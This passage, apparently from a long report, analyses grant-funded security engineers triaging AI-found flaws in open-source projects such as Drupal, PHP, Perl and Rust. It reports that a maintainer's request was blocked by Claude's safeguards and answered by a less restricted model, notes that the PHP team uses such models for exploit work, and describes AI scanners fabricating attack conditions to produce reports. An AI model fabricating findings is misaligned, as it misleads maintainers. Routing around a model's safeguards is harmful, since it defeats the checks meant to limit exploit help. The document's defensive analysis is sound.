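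Writing every patch by hand could also create a backlog. AI tools can examine more code as computing power increases, but Johnston and Pronchery can't write patches any faster, and the flaws they find will add to their work. FreeBSD will have to slow its search if confirmed flaws get too far ahead of repairs. Gordon Tetlow, the project's security officer, welcomed the chance to look for vulnerabilities instead of only responding to other people's reports.

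Some companies that use FreeBSD have offered to help. Netflix will test changes, especially to the networking code. NetApp and Verisign will suggest which parts to search and help check that patches do not break existing features. This relieves the engineers of some testing, though they still have to write the patches. The engineers also have free access to AI models during the project. FreeBSD may have to pay to keep scanning afterward.

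### Ruby ranks its packages by need

Ruby Central set up a team instead of hiring one person. Its *Strengthening Security for the Ruby Ecosystem* names seven members, including staff, outside consultants and a representative of Rails, Ruby's best-known framework for building websites. Ruby Central wants to relieve the shortage of people who can confirm flaws, so a team member must understand a package and verify the problem before reporting it to a maintainer.

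The team deliberately started small, with a single report about Nokogiri, a widely used Ruby package for reading web pages and similar documents. A specially written input could make one of the package's text searches hang. The maintainers quickly confirmed and fixed the problem. One report is enough to try out a procedure, but it shows little about how the team would handle hundreds.

Ruby packages are called gems. Ruby Central's *Security Engineers in Residence* gives the formula that decides which ones the team examines first:

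Priority = Criticality × (1 − Risk) × Maintenance

Criticality runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the ecosystem depends on a gem. Risk also runs from 0 to 1, but a score of 1 means the gem looks safe, so subtracting the score from 1 ranks dangerous gems higher. Maintenance ranges from 0.925 for a healthy gem to 1.25 for an abandoned one.

Suppose a popular gem has a criticality of 0.9 and a risk score of 0.3. If its maintainers have abandoned it, its priority is 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.25, or about 0.79. If they maintain it well, its priority is about 0.58. A little-used gem with a criticality of 0.1 can't have a priority above 0.125, even if it is abandoned and has the worst possible risk score.

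The ranking makes sense for a small team, but it puts obscure gems last, and those may have the least help of their own. An application can depend on many of them, and an attacker may need only one serious flaw. Ruby Central acknowledges this gap. It is working its way into the next 1,000 gems and does not yet cover the rest. Maintainers whose gems rank low can still ask for a review.

### Perl clears a backlog and sets a shorter clock

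Perl's task force has seven members and a $250,000 grant. It aims to reduce the backlog of vulnerabilities in Perl and its most important packages, and to shorten the time from a report to a published CVE. The CPAN Security Group says some of this work is necessary but too tedious to attract volunteers.

Divided equally, the grant comes to about $35,700 per member before any other expenses. That would not support seven full-time engineers for long, so the team probably has less time for the work than its size suggests. The Perl and Raku Foundation receives and manages the money, a role it has not played before.

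The group also argues that shared funding would save money. Companies that rely on Perl already pay their own staff to watch for advisories, maintain private patches and respond to emergencies. A shared team could do some of this work once for everyone. The argument is plausible, but the group gives no estimate of the savings, and companies may be reluctant to pay for work that also benefits competitors.

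Perl's approach to security could fail if it antagonises the volunteers it depends on. The CPAN Security Group's *CPANSec CNA and CVE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that authors can't opt out of having their packages analysed. The group normally publishes a vulnerability 14 days after notifying the maintainer, whether or not there is a fix. It can also issue a CVE when the author disagrees, although the author may dispute it.

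The group insists that this is not a deadline, since nobody has to fix anything. An author who wrote a package for fun 15 years ago may still see it as one. The policy is also hard to reconcile with Alpha-Omega's statement that the role involves no enforcement. The engineers do not force anyone to write a patch, but the prospect of publication still puts pressure on maintainers.

The group chose the shorter period because other people with AI tools can find the same flaws, which is much the same reason Linus Torvalds gave for the kernel. Ruby Central uses 90 days as an upper limit but gives maintainers more time if they are making progress. Neither organisation has published evidence that its approach protects users better. Members of Perl's group may temporarily take over a neglected package to release a fix if the author agrees.

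### Project V-LAT helps projects without a security team

Most of the grants go through an organisation that already serves an ecosystem. Many important projects have no such organisation, or belong to one without security staff. OSTIF's Project V-LAT sends help to projects like these.

The team has six full-time security researchers, three senior and three intermediate. Woeste's *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)* describes a backlog of about 450 reported issues. A researcher personally checks whether each issue is within the project's scope and reviews any proposed fix. The team then works with the maintainers on practical repairs. A person also submits each report, so maintainers do not have to argue with an automated agent.

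Christopher Robinson estimates two to eight hours per report, so reviewing 450 reports would take roughly 900 to 3,600 hours. Six researchers working 40 hours a week could finish in about four to 15 weeks, so clearing the backlog within six months looks feasible. But the estimate leaves out most of the work on fixes and any new reports that arrive in the meantime. The researchers also run their own searches for vulnerabilities, which could add to the backlog.

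V-LAT addresses the shortage of triage staff more directly than the other designs. Its researchers can move to whichever project needs them, while Finkelman and Gascón serve ecosystems they already know. But V-LAT's staff may have to learn an unfamiliar program each time and earn the trust of maintainers who have never heard of them. Their work could also stall if a project has no active maintainer to accept the fixes.

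### The Linux kernel

The kernel is the least documented of the 11 recipients. Alpha-Omega includes it in the programme's list, but it is unclear whom the money pays or what they do. In October Alpha-Omega described work to extend a memory-error detector to eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the kernel. It filed its autumn posts about Rust, Drupal and Node.js under the residence programme but not this one, so the work may be separate.

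A better detector would help developers confirm certain flaws but would do little about the duplicate reports on the kernel's private security list. An engineer who grouped the duplicates and answered the senders would help more directly. The kernel team's rule that people should report AI-found bugs in public may reduce the need for such an engineer, but reports of other bugs still reach the private list.

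### What happens when the grants run out

Erlang's team is the clearest evidence that these posts can be too small and too short. It has the equivalent of 1.3 full-time security employees, which the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation calls "not enough". In August the foundation reported 80 CVEs, up from one in January. That is about 62 per full-time employee, or roughly three every working day. The staff also check possible flaws that turn out to be harmless.

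The foundation welcomed how quickly Alpha-Omega helped, which suggests the fund can act faster than its usual 12-week application rounds. But in September the foundation warned that the grant would last only a few more months. Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme, which gives recipients more time but not permanent funding. The flow of reports may not slow by spring 2027, and newer AI models may find flaws that earlier scans missed.

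Several recipients are trying to prepare for this. PHP's engineer has to write a plan for continuing the work, and the Rust Foundation wants its engineer to document methods and prompts for whoever comes next. The Perl and Raku Foundation is setting up a way for companies to sponsor security work regularly. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation has concluded its own community must start paying immediately, because it knows of no other organisation that would take over.

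## How a report is checked, fixed and disclosed

The engineers' methods may stay in use after their contracts end. Several of the teams that Alpha-Omega funds use the same scanner, Scrutineer, and usually follow the same steps. An engineer chooses what to scan, tests the findings, drops those outside the project's scope, and helps the maintainer fix and announce the rest. GitHub and Microsoft took six projects through a similar process, and their results give some idea of how many findings it filters out.

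### Choosing what to scan

Jacob Finkelman could not scan every Rust crate, so the Rust Foundation built a database to decide which to scan first. It records each crate's recent downloads, since a flaw in a popular crate reaches more programs. It also records whether the crate contains code marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the memory checks that Rust normally makes.

Two other factors concern code that runs while a developer is building a program. A build script is a small program that prepares a crate for use, and a procedural macro writes extra code automatically. Both run on the developer's computer, so a flaw in either could put the developer at risk as well as the program's users. The database also records whether software that the Rust project ships depends on the crate, and whether another team is already scanning it.

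Finkelman lists these factors without their weights, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranking as they can with Ruby Central's formula. The "unsafe" marker is a good guide to memory errors but not to logic bugs, which Sergei G also found in Rust packages, so a crate with no unsafe code could still deserve an early scan.

During Finkelman's first month, he and others improved the scanner enough that he scanned some crates a second time. A later version of the scanner, or a newer model, might therefore find problems in a crate that had a clean result.

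### How Scrutineer works

Scrutineer runs on the engineer's computer and uses Anthropic's Claude. According to its documentation (Alpha-Omega's *scrutineer*), the engineer enters a project's web address, and Scrutineer copies the code and starts a series of "skills". Each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with a small program attached. An engineer can change a check by editing the instructions, without altering the rest of the tool.

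Some skills collect background on which packages the project publishes, which other programs depend on them, which vulnerabilities already have advisories and who really maintains the code. Another skill drafts a threat model, a statement of what an attacker might control and what the project promises to protect. It marks each point as documented or inferred, so that a person can check the guesses.

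The main audit then works in two passes. In the first, Claude lists every place where the code does something potentially dangerous, such as running a command or opening a file. In the second, it works backwards from each place to see whether an outsider's input can reach it. In Foldaway, the list would include the line that saves each file, and the trace would lead back to the file names in an archive that a stranger uploaded. Two scans of the same code should produce much the same list, which makes it easier to see what a scan covered. The audit takes a few minutes for a typical project.

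For each suspected flaw, Scrutineer produces a severity rating, a standard category, a link to the line of code, the affected versions and a six-step explanation. The finding then passes through eight stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What the engineer does next |
|---|---|---|
| New | The audit has produced a finding | Verify it, skip to triage or reject it |
| Enriched | A second check has run | Review the result |
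| Triaged | The engineer has confirmed the flaw | Prepare the report |
| Ready | A draft report exists | Send it to the maintainer |
| Reported | The maintainer has the report | Wait for a reply |
| Acknowledged | The maintainer is working on a fix | Wait for the fix |
| Fixed | A patch is available | Publish the advisory |
| Published | The advisory is public | Nothing |

A person has to approve each move, which should keep raw AI output away from maintainers. Scrutineer makes careful work easier but doesn't guarantee it, because the engineer can skip the second check by choosing to trust the audit. Alpha-Omega warns that a report sent through GitHub is hard to withdraw, and advises new users to practise on their own projects.

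Alpha-Omega's documentation compares scanning a project with Scrutineer to running the project's code, because a malicious project could attack the computer that scans it. Scrutineer normally runs each scan in a disposable container that can contact only approved websites, although some programs can get around the network restriction. If the container software is missing, the scan runs without isolation. The web page that displays the findings has no password, so an engineer who opened it to a network would be sharing a list of unpatched vulnerabilities with everyone on that network.

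### Testing findings and removing duplicates

Scrutineer gives each finding a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its content. When an engineer repeats a scan, a finding with a matching fingerprint updates the old entry instead of creating another. If the same mistake appears in several places, Scrutineer lists all the locations under one finding. Engineers can also import results from other tools, and the fingerprints prevent duplicates if they import the same results again.

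This keeps duplicates off one engineer's list but does little about duplicates from strangers, like those on the Linux kernel's private list. Each copy of Scrutineer has its own database, so two people scanning the same library can't see each other's findings. The Rust Foundation's record of other teams' scans helps a little, and a shared clearinghouse could help more.

The second check tests a finding against the newest version of the code. Scrutineer records the flaw as still present, fixed, or not reproduced. Many findings fail this check, but a false report can pass if its test starts from a situation that cannot occur.

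*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* says AI tools invent such situations to have something to report. In its author's experience, this happens most when someone asks for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. A report on Foldaway might show an archive overwriting part of a website, but only after the attacker has changed the website's settings. The proof of concept would run, but an attacker who could already change the settings would not need to exploit Foldaway.

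OSTIF leaves this judgement to its V-LAT researchers, and maintainers have their own ways of making it. One maintainer, writing in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, repeatedly challenges an AI agent's conclusions about a report. The agent usually ends up writing the sender a long explanation of why the report is wrong. Less often, it convinces the maintainer that the vulnerability is real. The maintainer now demands much stronger evidence, after letting through some reports that should have been challenged more.

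A higher threshold for accepting a report saves time but makes the maintainer more likely to dismiss a real flaw. Arguing with a language model is also an unreliable test, because the model may change a correct answer when challenged. Running the proof of concept gives better evidence if somebody has checked its starting conditions.

### How one sentence can rule out many reports

A project can say in advance which conditions an attack may depend on and still count as a vulnerability. Rust's *Security policy* says that the compiler, the package manager Cargo and the project's other tools treat a user's code and dependencies as trustworthy, so attacks that depend on compiling or analysing a malicious project do not count as vulnerabilities in those tools.

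That assumption excludes a large class of reports. Build scripts exist to run commands, so anyone can write a malicious one and show that Cargo runs it. An AI tool could produce any number of these demonstrations by changing the command, and the policy would exclude them all even though they work.

Foldaway's maintainers could write: "Foldaway must unpack archives from strangers safely, but the program using it must choose a safe destination folder." This would exclude every report that begins with an attacker choosing the folder. The original flaw would stay in scope because it came from a file name inside the archive.

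On October 8, Alpha-Omega published advice from the Rust Foundation that describing a project's intended use could "drastically reduce" poor AI reports. The best example is curl, whose disclosure policy names sixteen kinds of problem that the project does not treat as security issues. In *not a security issue* (2026), a developer describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl in May. The scanners read the policy and applied it to their own findings.

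One scanner found that curl's code for handling web forms called itself again for every part of a form, with no limit. It then wrote a 150,000-line settings file that made curl crash. It classed the problem as an ordinary bug because an attacker would first have to persuade someone to run curl with that file. Without the policy, the developer might have received a vulnerability report with the crash as convincing evidence.

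The reasons in curl's policy matter as much as the list. For example, the policy explains that a transfer that never ends is not a vulnerability because programs using curl must already cope with stalled connections. A scanner can apply that reasoning to cases the policy doesn't list. A general statement such as "denial of service is out of scope" would help it much less with those cases.

The developer also suggests excluding cases where a program's behaviour differs from its documentation, which AI scanners report constantly. Such a difference is just a bug unless the program fails to provide a protection described in the documentation. For example, a function has a vulnerability if it is documented as making text safe for a web page but doesn't.

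The developer thought the curl scans produced less noise than similar scans of projects without a written policy, but didn't measure the difference, and curl's unusually well-tested code may also have reduced the noise. The policy had been public for months when Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl its November batch of supposed vulnerabilities, yet most of them were ordinary bugs. curl's stricter standard explains some of this, but the result suggests that a written policy helps only if the scanner reads it and applies it correctly.

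A policy also can't stop someone from reporting an invented flaw without reading anything. And it can be too broad. If Foldaway's maintainers declared all archives trustworthy, they would get fewer reports, but websites would still open archives from strangers.

### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft published results from a pilot called Codename MDASH. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the pilot removed at least 95% of the findings before maintainers saw them.

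A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched the code. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven researchers at Microsoft then tested the remaining findings by hand and worked out how to fix them. The team contacted the maintainers only after this was done.

The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By November 15, their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. The other 44 reports may still be waiting for attention, or the maintainers may have rejected some of them. At least about 56% of the reports were therefore valid, and the share may be much higher.

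An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much more efficient. At that rate, reading 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours, and reading 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours. The saving assumes that someone would otherwise have sent the projects all the raw findings.

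Much of this work moved to the researchers. They spent about two days on each project, which received 16 or 17 reports on average. Checking each report therefore took about an hour of work if one person did it, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. Alpha-Omega hopes to help at least 10,000 projects. At two days each, that would take roughly 80 years of working days, whether one researcher or a team of seven handled each project. Human checking on this scale would need far more people, unless most projects had very few findings.

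Maintainers had fixed 56% of the MDASH reports, compared with 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, but the two figures may count fixes differently. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only when the maintainers have created and released a fix. If "released" means an official new version, the comparable MDASH figure is the 14 shipped fixes, or 14%.

The conditions also favoured MDASH. The maintainers of all six projects had recently received money and training from GitHub's own security fund. The pilot had no comparison group that received the same findings without the human checks or suggested fixes. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a success. Still, the findings were clearly not slop, because maintainers fixed the problems in more than half of the reports.

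The totals don't show how many real flaws the filter discarded. Strict checking protects maintainers from false reports, but a vulnerability that the researchers wrongly discarded would remain in the code.

### Who writes the patch

A Netty maintainer told the MDASH team that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and that fixing them depends on how much time maintainers have. The team therefore included a proposed fix in its reports. FreeBSD's engineers, however, write their own patches by hand.

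Once an engineer has confirmed a finding, Scrutineer can draft a patch. It makes the smallest change it can and reuses the project's existing safety checks where possible. If it can't distinguish the dangerous use of a piece of code from legitimate ones, it doesn't draft a patch. The engineer reviews the draft before the maintainer receives it.

A later skill checks whether the patch would break other people's software. For Foldaway, it would look for popular programs that rely on saving files outside the chosen folder. The skill only reads code and package information, so its results are sometimes inconclusive. The check is still sensible because the Linux Foundation's survey found that fear of breaking something was a common reason for postponing fixes.

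These drafts save maintainers some writing, but maintainers still have to review and understand each change because they will be responsible for any problem it causes. A suggested patch probably saves the most time when the maintainer knows the code well but has not had time to look for a solution.

Most users install official releases, so a patch the project has accepted doesn't help them until the next release. Scrutineer keeps checking for a release that contains the fix. This matters because only 14 of the 55 fixes in the MDASH results had shipped.

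### Private advisories on GitHub

Many of these reports reach maintainers through GitHub's private reporting system. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects are enabling it and that researchers are using it more than ever. The system also changes how maintainers work.

In an Alpha-Omega post, Ulises Gascón explains that the report appears quietly in the project's security tab, and often only one person receives it. If the report is valid, the maintainer can build the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, but the project's automated tests don't run there.

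When the fix is ready, GitHub merges all the private changes at once. They appear on each version of the code as a single edit titled "Merge commit from fork". Projects that generate their release notes from edit titles have to rewrite this one. The title may also help attackers, who could search public code for it and look at what changed.

The maintainer then publishes the advisory, and GitHub deletes the private copy, including the review comments and rejected solutions. GitHub warns the maintainer just before the deletion. Maintainers who want a record of their reasoning have to save it first, which is easy to forget during an emergency. Without that record, the team may later have to work out again why it rejected a simpler fix.

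Waiting for a CVE to be assigned can cause a further delay. One maintainer complained in an online discussion that GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, and had begun releasing fixes with the number still pending. This is a single complaint, but a similar delay elsewhere would leave automated scanners unable to match a known flaw to its CVE for weeks after the fix.

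Gascón has collected workarounds for these problems in *The Maintainer's Guide to GitHub Security Advisories*, first released in October. It has a one-page summary for the first five minutes after a report arrives, followed by ten short chapters. The methods come from Express and Lodash, which share triage among several people and write down their threat models. The guide should help maintainers dealing with their first report, but only GitHub can restore the missing tests.

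### When a fix reveals the flaw

Private advisories are based on the assumption that secrecy protects users until a fix is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, thinks AI has weakened this assumption. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes what happened when he repaired cohttp, an OCaml library for building web services.

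In August, Madhavapeddy received a private report that cohttp was vulnerable to path traversal, the same kind of mistake as Foldaway's. Someone had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable. He asked Fable to look for related problems, but its security restrictions blocked the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did not block it and found several. His AI agent also wrote a working attack on a local server in under a minute.

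Madhavapeddy then posted his proposed fix publicly so that other developers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. Within about ten minutes of his post, his website was receiving the same kind of attack. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for clues.

His stronger claim is that attackers may not need to see a fix at all. He found that his own agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, so a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten part of the code might be enough for an attacker to find it. He cites an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities with their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them.

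He also cites a measure showing that attackers first exploited a vulnerability an average of about 63 days after its patch in 2018–19, and now do so an average of seven days before it. In one recent case, an attack on the Python tool marimo came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept.

The cohttp case is good evidence against reviewing a security fix in public before releasing it. It is weaker evidence against embargoes, because the suspicious requests arrived after Madhavapeddy made the fix public. The timing could also be a coincidence, since automated programs have tried path traversal on websites for many years, though he says the requests matched the bug exactly.

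The other figures need similar care. A CVE description contains much more information than a rumour, and 15 vulnerabilities is a small sample. The average of minus seven days includes flaws that attackers found themselves, so it can't show how often an embargo leaked. The claim about rumours depends mostly on Madhavapeddy's own test, in which he already knew there was something to find.

Other writers have largely agreed with him. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, had argued in July that publishing a patch used to give defenders some time because attackers needed skill and patience to work out the flaw. Now, finding the relevant change takes minutes, and an AI model can explain it in seconds. A wrong answer barely slows an attacker, who can ask again. This argument applies to every open source fix, including one that stayed secret until the day of release.

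Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, endorsed Madhavapeddy's warning and quoted Simon Willison, who thought that open source communities needed new ways to protect their users. One of Schneier's readers doubted that AI would remove attackers' basic advantage of needing only one weakness while defenders must protect everything. Another asked whether a project that worked only on security might eventually run out of flaws to fix. The reader suggested that if this took one to three years, the right response would be very different than if the flaws never ran out.

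According to another reader's summary, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously and using "virtual patches", which block an attack before it reaches a vulnerable program. But developing a fix in private means fewer people can review it. Frequent releases help only if users install them, and Madhavapeddy admits that OCaml's developers, unlike Google's Chrome team, do not control the systems that run their software. A virtual patch can protect a website behind a filtering service but not a copy of curl inside a car.

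Madhavapeddy and Linus Torvalds both start from the idea that bugs found with AI do not stay secret. Torvalds wanted people to report such bugs in public, while Madhavapeddy thinks public discussion before a release invites attacks. Both could be right about different flaws. Public handling does little harm when a bug is minor or many people have already found it, but a serious flaw that few people know about is worth hiding until users can install a fix.

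curl's policy of keeping only high- and critical-severity reports private is close to this compromise. It would also give Finkelman a reasonable starting point for Rust, although someone has to judge the severity correctly before deciding where to discuss the bug.

For Foldaway, it would be safest to build and test the patch in private, then publish the code, the new version and the advisory together. This would avoid the days of public review, which is when Madhavapeddy's website came under attack. But the two volunteers would need to have everything ready at the same time, without GitHub's automated tests.

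## What the funded teams have achieved so far

Drupal has published more about the results of its grant than any other recipient. The website-building system consists of a central program, Drupal core, and many add-ons, called contributed projects or modules. A volunteer Security Team handles security reports about both. On May 19, 2026, the nonprofit Drupal Association announced that Alpha-Omega would pay for extra help for this team (TheDropTimes, *Drupal Association Secures Alpha-Omega Grant for AI-Era Security Work*, 2026). The work began in June.

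### Why Drupal hired several people part-time

Tiffany Farriss, who helps coordinate the grant for the Drupal Association, explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the Security Team needs fixes as well as findings of possible flaws. Drupal does not let engineers approve their own fixes, so a second person has to review each one. A single full-time engineer would probably have produced findings faster than the volunteers could review them.

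If that engineer wrote ten fixes a week and the volunteers had time to review four, the queue would grow by six a week and reach about 150 after six months. Hiring another engineer to write fixes would only make it longer. The Association had learned from an earlier Drupal funding programme, Drupal 8 Accelerate, to pay for every stage of the work.

The Association therefore divided the money among several part-time roles. Drew Webber scans Drupal's code and writes patches. Greg Knaddison and Michael Hess, both from the volunteer Security Team, triage submissions and review patches. Neil Drumm works on Drupal.org, which distributes Drupal's packages and updates, so a break-in there could affect many websites. Farriss and Tim Lehnen coordinate the project.

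Some of this money pays for work that volunteers would have done anyway, as Farriss acknowledges about the two reviewers. Paying them helps them keep going, but the grant adds fewer hours of work than the list of roles suggests.

### Drupal's first six weeks

The Association had promised Alpha-Omega that the team would resolve at least eight security issues in six months, and the team resolved ten in six weeks. At that pace, it would resolve about 43 in six months, more than five times the minimum. The target seems too low to be a useful test, perhaps because the Association set it before anyone knew how many valid reports would arrive.

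The team also filed more than 30 issues and contributed to more than ten published advisories and CVEs. One concerned a critical flaw in Drupal core that an outsider had reported and the team helped to fix quickly. According to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*, an attacker could exploit it only with permission to change content through a particular interface, and only on sites that used an unusual type of data field.

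Webber and the others wrote five AI skills and a collection of rules for Opengrep, an open source static analysis tool, which the volunteers can keep using after the grant ends. Each targets one class of vulnerability. Once someone has recognised a type of mistake, the team can use a rule to search many modules for it cheaply, without paying for another AI scan.

Another tool processes about 40,000 old emails from the Security Team's mailbox. It labels each message by type of flaw and flags duplicates, so a volunteer who receives a new report can more easily check whether someone sent the same one years ago. The emails may describe vulnerabilities that are still secret, so the team uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Farriss does not give an error rate for the labels. If the tool wrongly marked a new flaw as a duplicate, the volunteers might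 overlook it.

Farriss had expected the main task to be finding and fixing flaws. After six weeks, the harder problem seemed to be adapting Drupal's process to the many AI-assisted reports, which were better than the team had expected. Most of the new tools help after a report has reached the volunteers. The team now wanted to check automatically, before a person reads a report, whether it contains enough context and instructions for reproducing the flaw. It also planned to draft a standard for AI-assisted reports. Drupal core's maintainers asked for limits, such as no automated comments on every code change.

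### A sixfold rise in advisories

Drupal's *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026) gives monthly figures for security advisories. The July and August figure in the table is the total minus the other months.

| Period | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 8 a month |
| June | 28 |
| July and August together | 48 |
| September | 74 |
| October | 106 |
| June to October | 256 |
| Previous 30 months | 250 |

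Drupal published about 51 security advisories a month from June to October, up from about eight a month over the previous 30 months. July and August were slightly quieter than June, and October alone accounted for two fifths of the five-month total. The volume stayed high afterwards. In early December, Drupal issued 45 advisories, more than five months' worth at the earlier rate, for 36 contributed projects (TheDropTimes, *Drupal Issues 45 Security Advisories Across 36 Contributed Projects*, 2026).

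Some advisories, however, tell site owners to uninstall a module because no supported version contains a fix. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Marks 16 Contributed Projects Unsupported in Ten Weeks* (2026) describes 16 of these, published between June 10 and August 19. Drupal issues them when a module's maintainers do not respond after several attempts to resolve a report. Five of the ten advisories published on July 22 were of this kind, according to TheDropTimes' *Ten Drupal Contrib Advisories Split Between Fixes and Unsupported Projects*.

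These notices are numbered in the same series as other advisories, so Drupal's total probably includes them. If so, they account for about a fifth of the 76 advisories from June to August. The notices are useful because site owners can then remove a dangerous module, but they don't count as 16 modules repaired by the funded team. Few sites may have been affected. On August 24, Drupal.org listed one, eight and 24 sites using the latest three modules.

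One release can also fix the flaws described in many advisories. Of the 20 advisories that Drupal published on September 9, 11 concerned a single login module, and users could fix all 11 by installing one new version (TheDropTimes, *Drupal Security Team Publishes 20 Contributed-Project Advisories, 11 for SAML SSO*, 2026). That module accounts for about 15% of September's advisories.

### How much of the rise is due to the grant

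The number of advisories can rise because people find more flaws, because the Security Team handles reports faster, or both. The number the team can publish is limited by the supply of valid reports or by its capacity to process them, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the volunteers could always have handled 30 reports a month but received only eight valid ones, and so published eight advisories a month. If 28 valid reports arrived in June, they could have published all 28 without new money. In October, they would have published 30 and left the other 76 waiting. In this example, the grant made no difference to June's total but greatly increased October's. Nobody outside Drupal knows the real limit, because the volunteers may never have received enough reports before June to reach it.

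The number of vulnerabilities found in Drupal certainly rose a lot. It might well have risen without a grant, because curl, which is not among the funded ecosystems, also had a surge in confirmed vulnerabilities. But the grant did lead to some of the extra discoveries, since Webber was scanning Drupal's code with AI.

Early results suggest the team may have helped with around a quarter of Drupal's advisories. Drupal published 28 in June and perhaps 12 in the first half of July, about 40 in six weeks, and the team contributed to "more than 10" advisories and CVEs. The share could be smaller, because an advisory and its CVE may be counted separately, and "contributed" could mean anything from writing the patch to checking a document. The share could also have grown by October.

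Drupal's capacity also grew outside the grant. In October, the Drupal Security Team (2026) made four provisional members full members. They had already been helping during their trial period, so this probably added less capacity than four new people would have.

The grant probably helped Drupal publish more advisories, since it paid for reviewers as well as for someone to find flaws. Drupal concluded that funding the complete workflow had kept its volunteer process moving. But it has not published how many reports it received each month, how many are still waiting or how long each one took. Without those figures, outsiders can't separate the grant's effect from the general surge.

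### Drupal shortens its security support

Within a week of publishing these results, Drupal told site owners that it could no longer support each version for as long as before. Drupal (2026) said AI tools had brought a "tsunami" of security reports, which created more work than the Security Team could sustain, especially with its current funding.

Drupal releases a new minor version, such as 11.3 or 11.4, about every six months. Since 2018, each has received security fixes for 12 months, but from 2027 most will receive them for eight months. Major versions, such as Drupal 11, will still have at least four years of support.

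The change saves work because maintainers have to backport each fix, which means adapting it to every older version they still support. Drupal usually supported two minor versions of the same major version at once, but under the new schedule it will do so for only two months out of every six. The average therefore falls from 2 to about 1.33, a reduction of one third. Drupal expects to save 30% of the backporting work for core advisories. The saving may be slightly below a third because the last minor version in each major series will keep 12 months of support.

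*Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026) reports that site owners will have about two months to move to a new minor version before fixes for the old one stop. They previously had about six. Sites that update promptly may benefit if the Security Team releases fixes sooner, but those that update once a year will go several months without security fixes.

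Preparing the releases is another bottleneck. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes a set of security releases in November 2025 that required 39 changesets, or separate groups of code edits, and were not ready until after 23:00 UTC, later than planned. Drupal's release managers calculated that six advisories affecting seven maintained branches of the code could require up to 86 changesets, or 94 if software that Drupal depends on also needed an update.

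The six fixes in seven branches took more than 42 changesets, partly because of a policy from 2011. Release managers build a security update from the previous official release, so that users don't receive unrelated changes. They then have to reconcile the fix with the newer code that developers are working on, which can cause conflicts. The managers have proposed changes to the process.

The November 2025 delay happened seven months before the funded team began work, so the AI surge did not create this bottleneck, but the surge did make it more important. The grant does not include a release manager, though Drumm's packaging work could help. The Association applied the lesson about funding every stage only as far as review, and left release preparation mostly to people whose funding was shrinking.

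The Drupal Association may struggle to fill the gap. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Association Reserves Fall Below Board Minimum After Two Years of Shortfalls* (2026) reports that the Association forecasts another shortfall for 2026. Its management does not intend to save money by cutting services the Drupal project relies on. Farriss had already argued after six weeks that security work and release management need lasting support from the community itself.

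### PHP's fixes and its extra bugs

Drupal and many other web systems are written in the programming language PHP. The PHP Foundation hired Volker Dusch as its full-time security engineer and published his first results in June in *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*. Dusch and his helpers had scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and nearly all the large frameworks, and had spoken to 35 maintainers. They had reported hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, and maintainers had already published nearly 100 fixes.

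When around 200 code repositories applied the same fix because they shared a template, Dusch counted it once. Counting each repository would have roughly tripled his total, so these figures can depend heavily on a counting choice that readers don't see.

If "hundreds" means at least 200, maintainers had fixed at most about half of the findings. The rest may have been false positives, ordinary bugs or problems that maintainers had not yet reached. Dusch mostly generated reproducers, small tests that trigger a suspected flaw, and left the maintainers to decide whether each finding was a vulnerability. The maintainers had offered to do this, and he reported only one negative interaction. Still, the method leaves much of the triage to maintainers, whose workload the grant is meant to reduce.

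Few of the maintainers Dusch spoke to asked him for help with reports from strangers. They said these reports had improved considerably in recent months, and many used their own AI coding agents to check them. The PHP Foundation had announced the team partly because poor AI-generated reports were wasting maintainers' time, but for the people Dusch spoke to, that problem had already eased by June. They may not be typical, since they looked after popular packages and had time to talk to him.

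Dusch could help in harder cases. Commercial AI models sometimes refuse to work on an exploit, even for a maintainer who only wants to confirm a flaw. The PHP team has access to models with fewer such restrictions. It also publishes advice, including the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), which begins with the reassurance that "a report is not a breach".

The PHP language itself was a harder case than the packages. Many people try new security tools on it because it is so well known, and its complex code makes the tools' results less reliable. By June, Dusch had not had much time to help PHP's developers.

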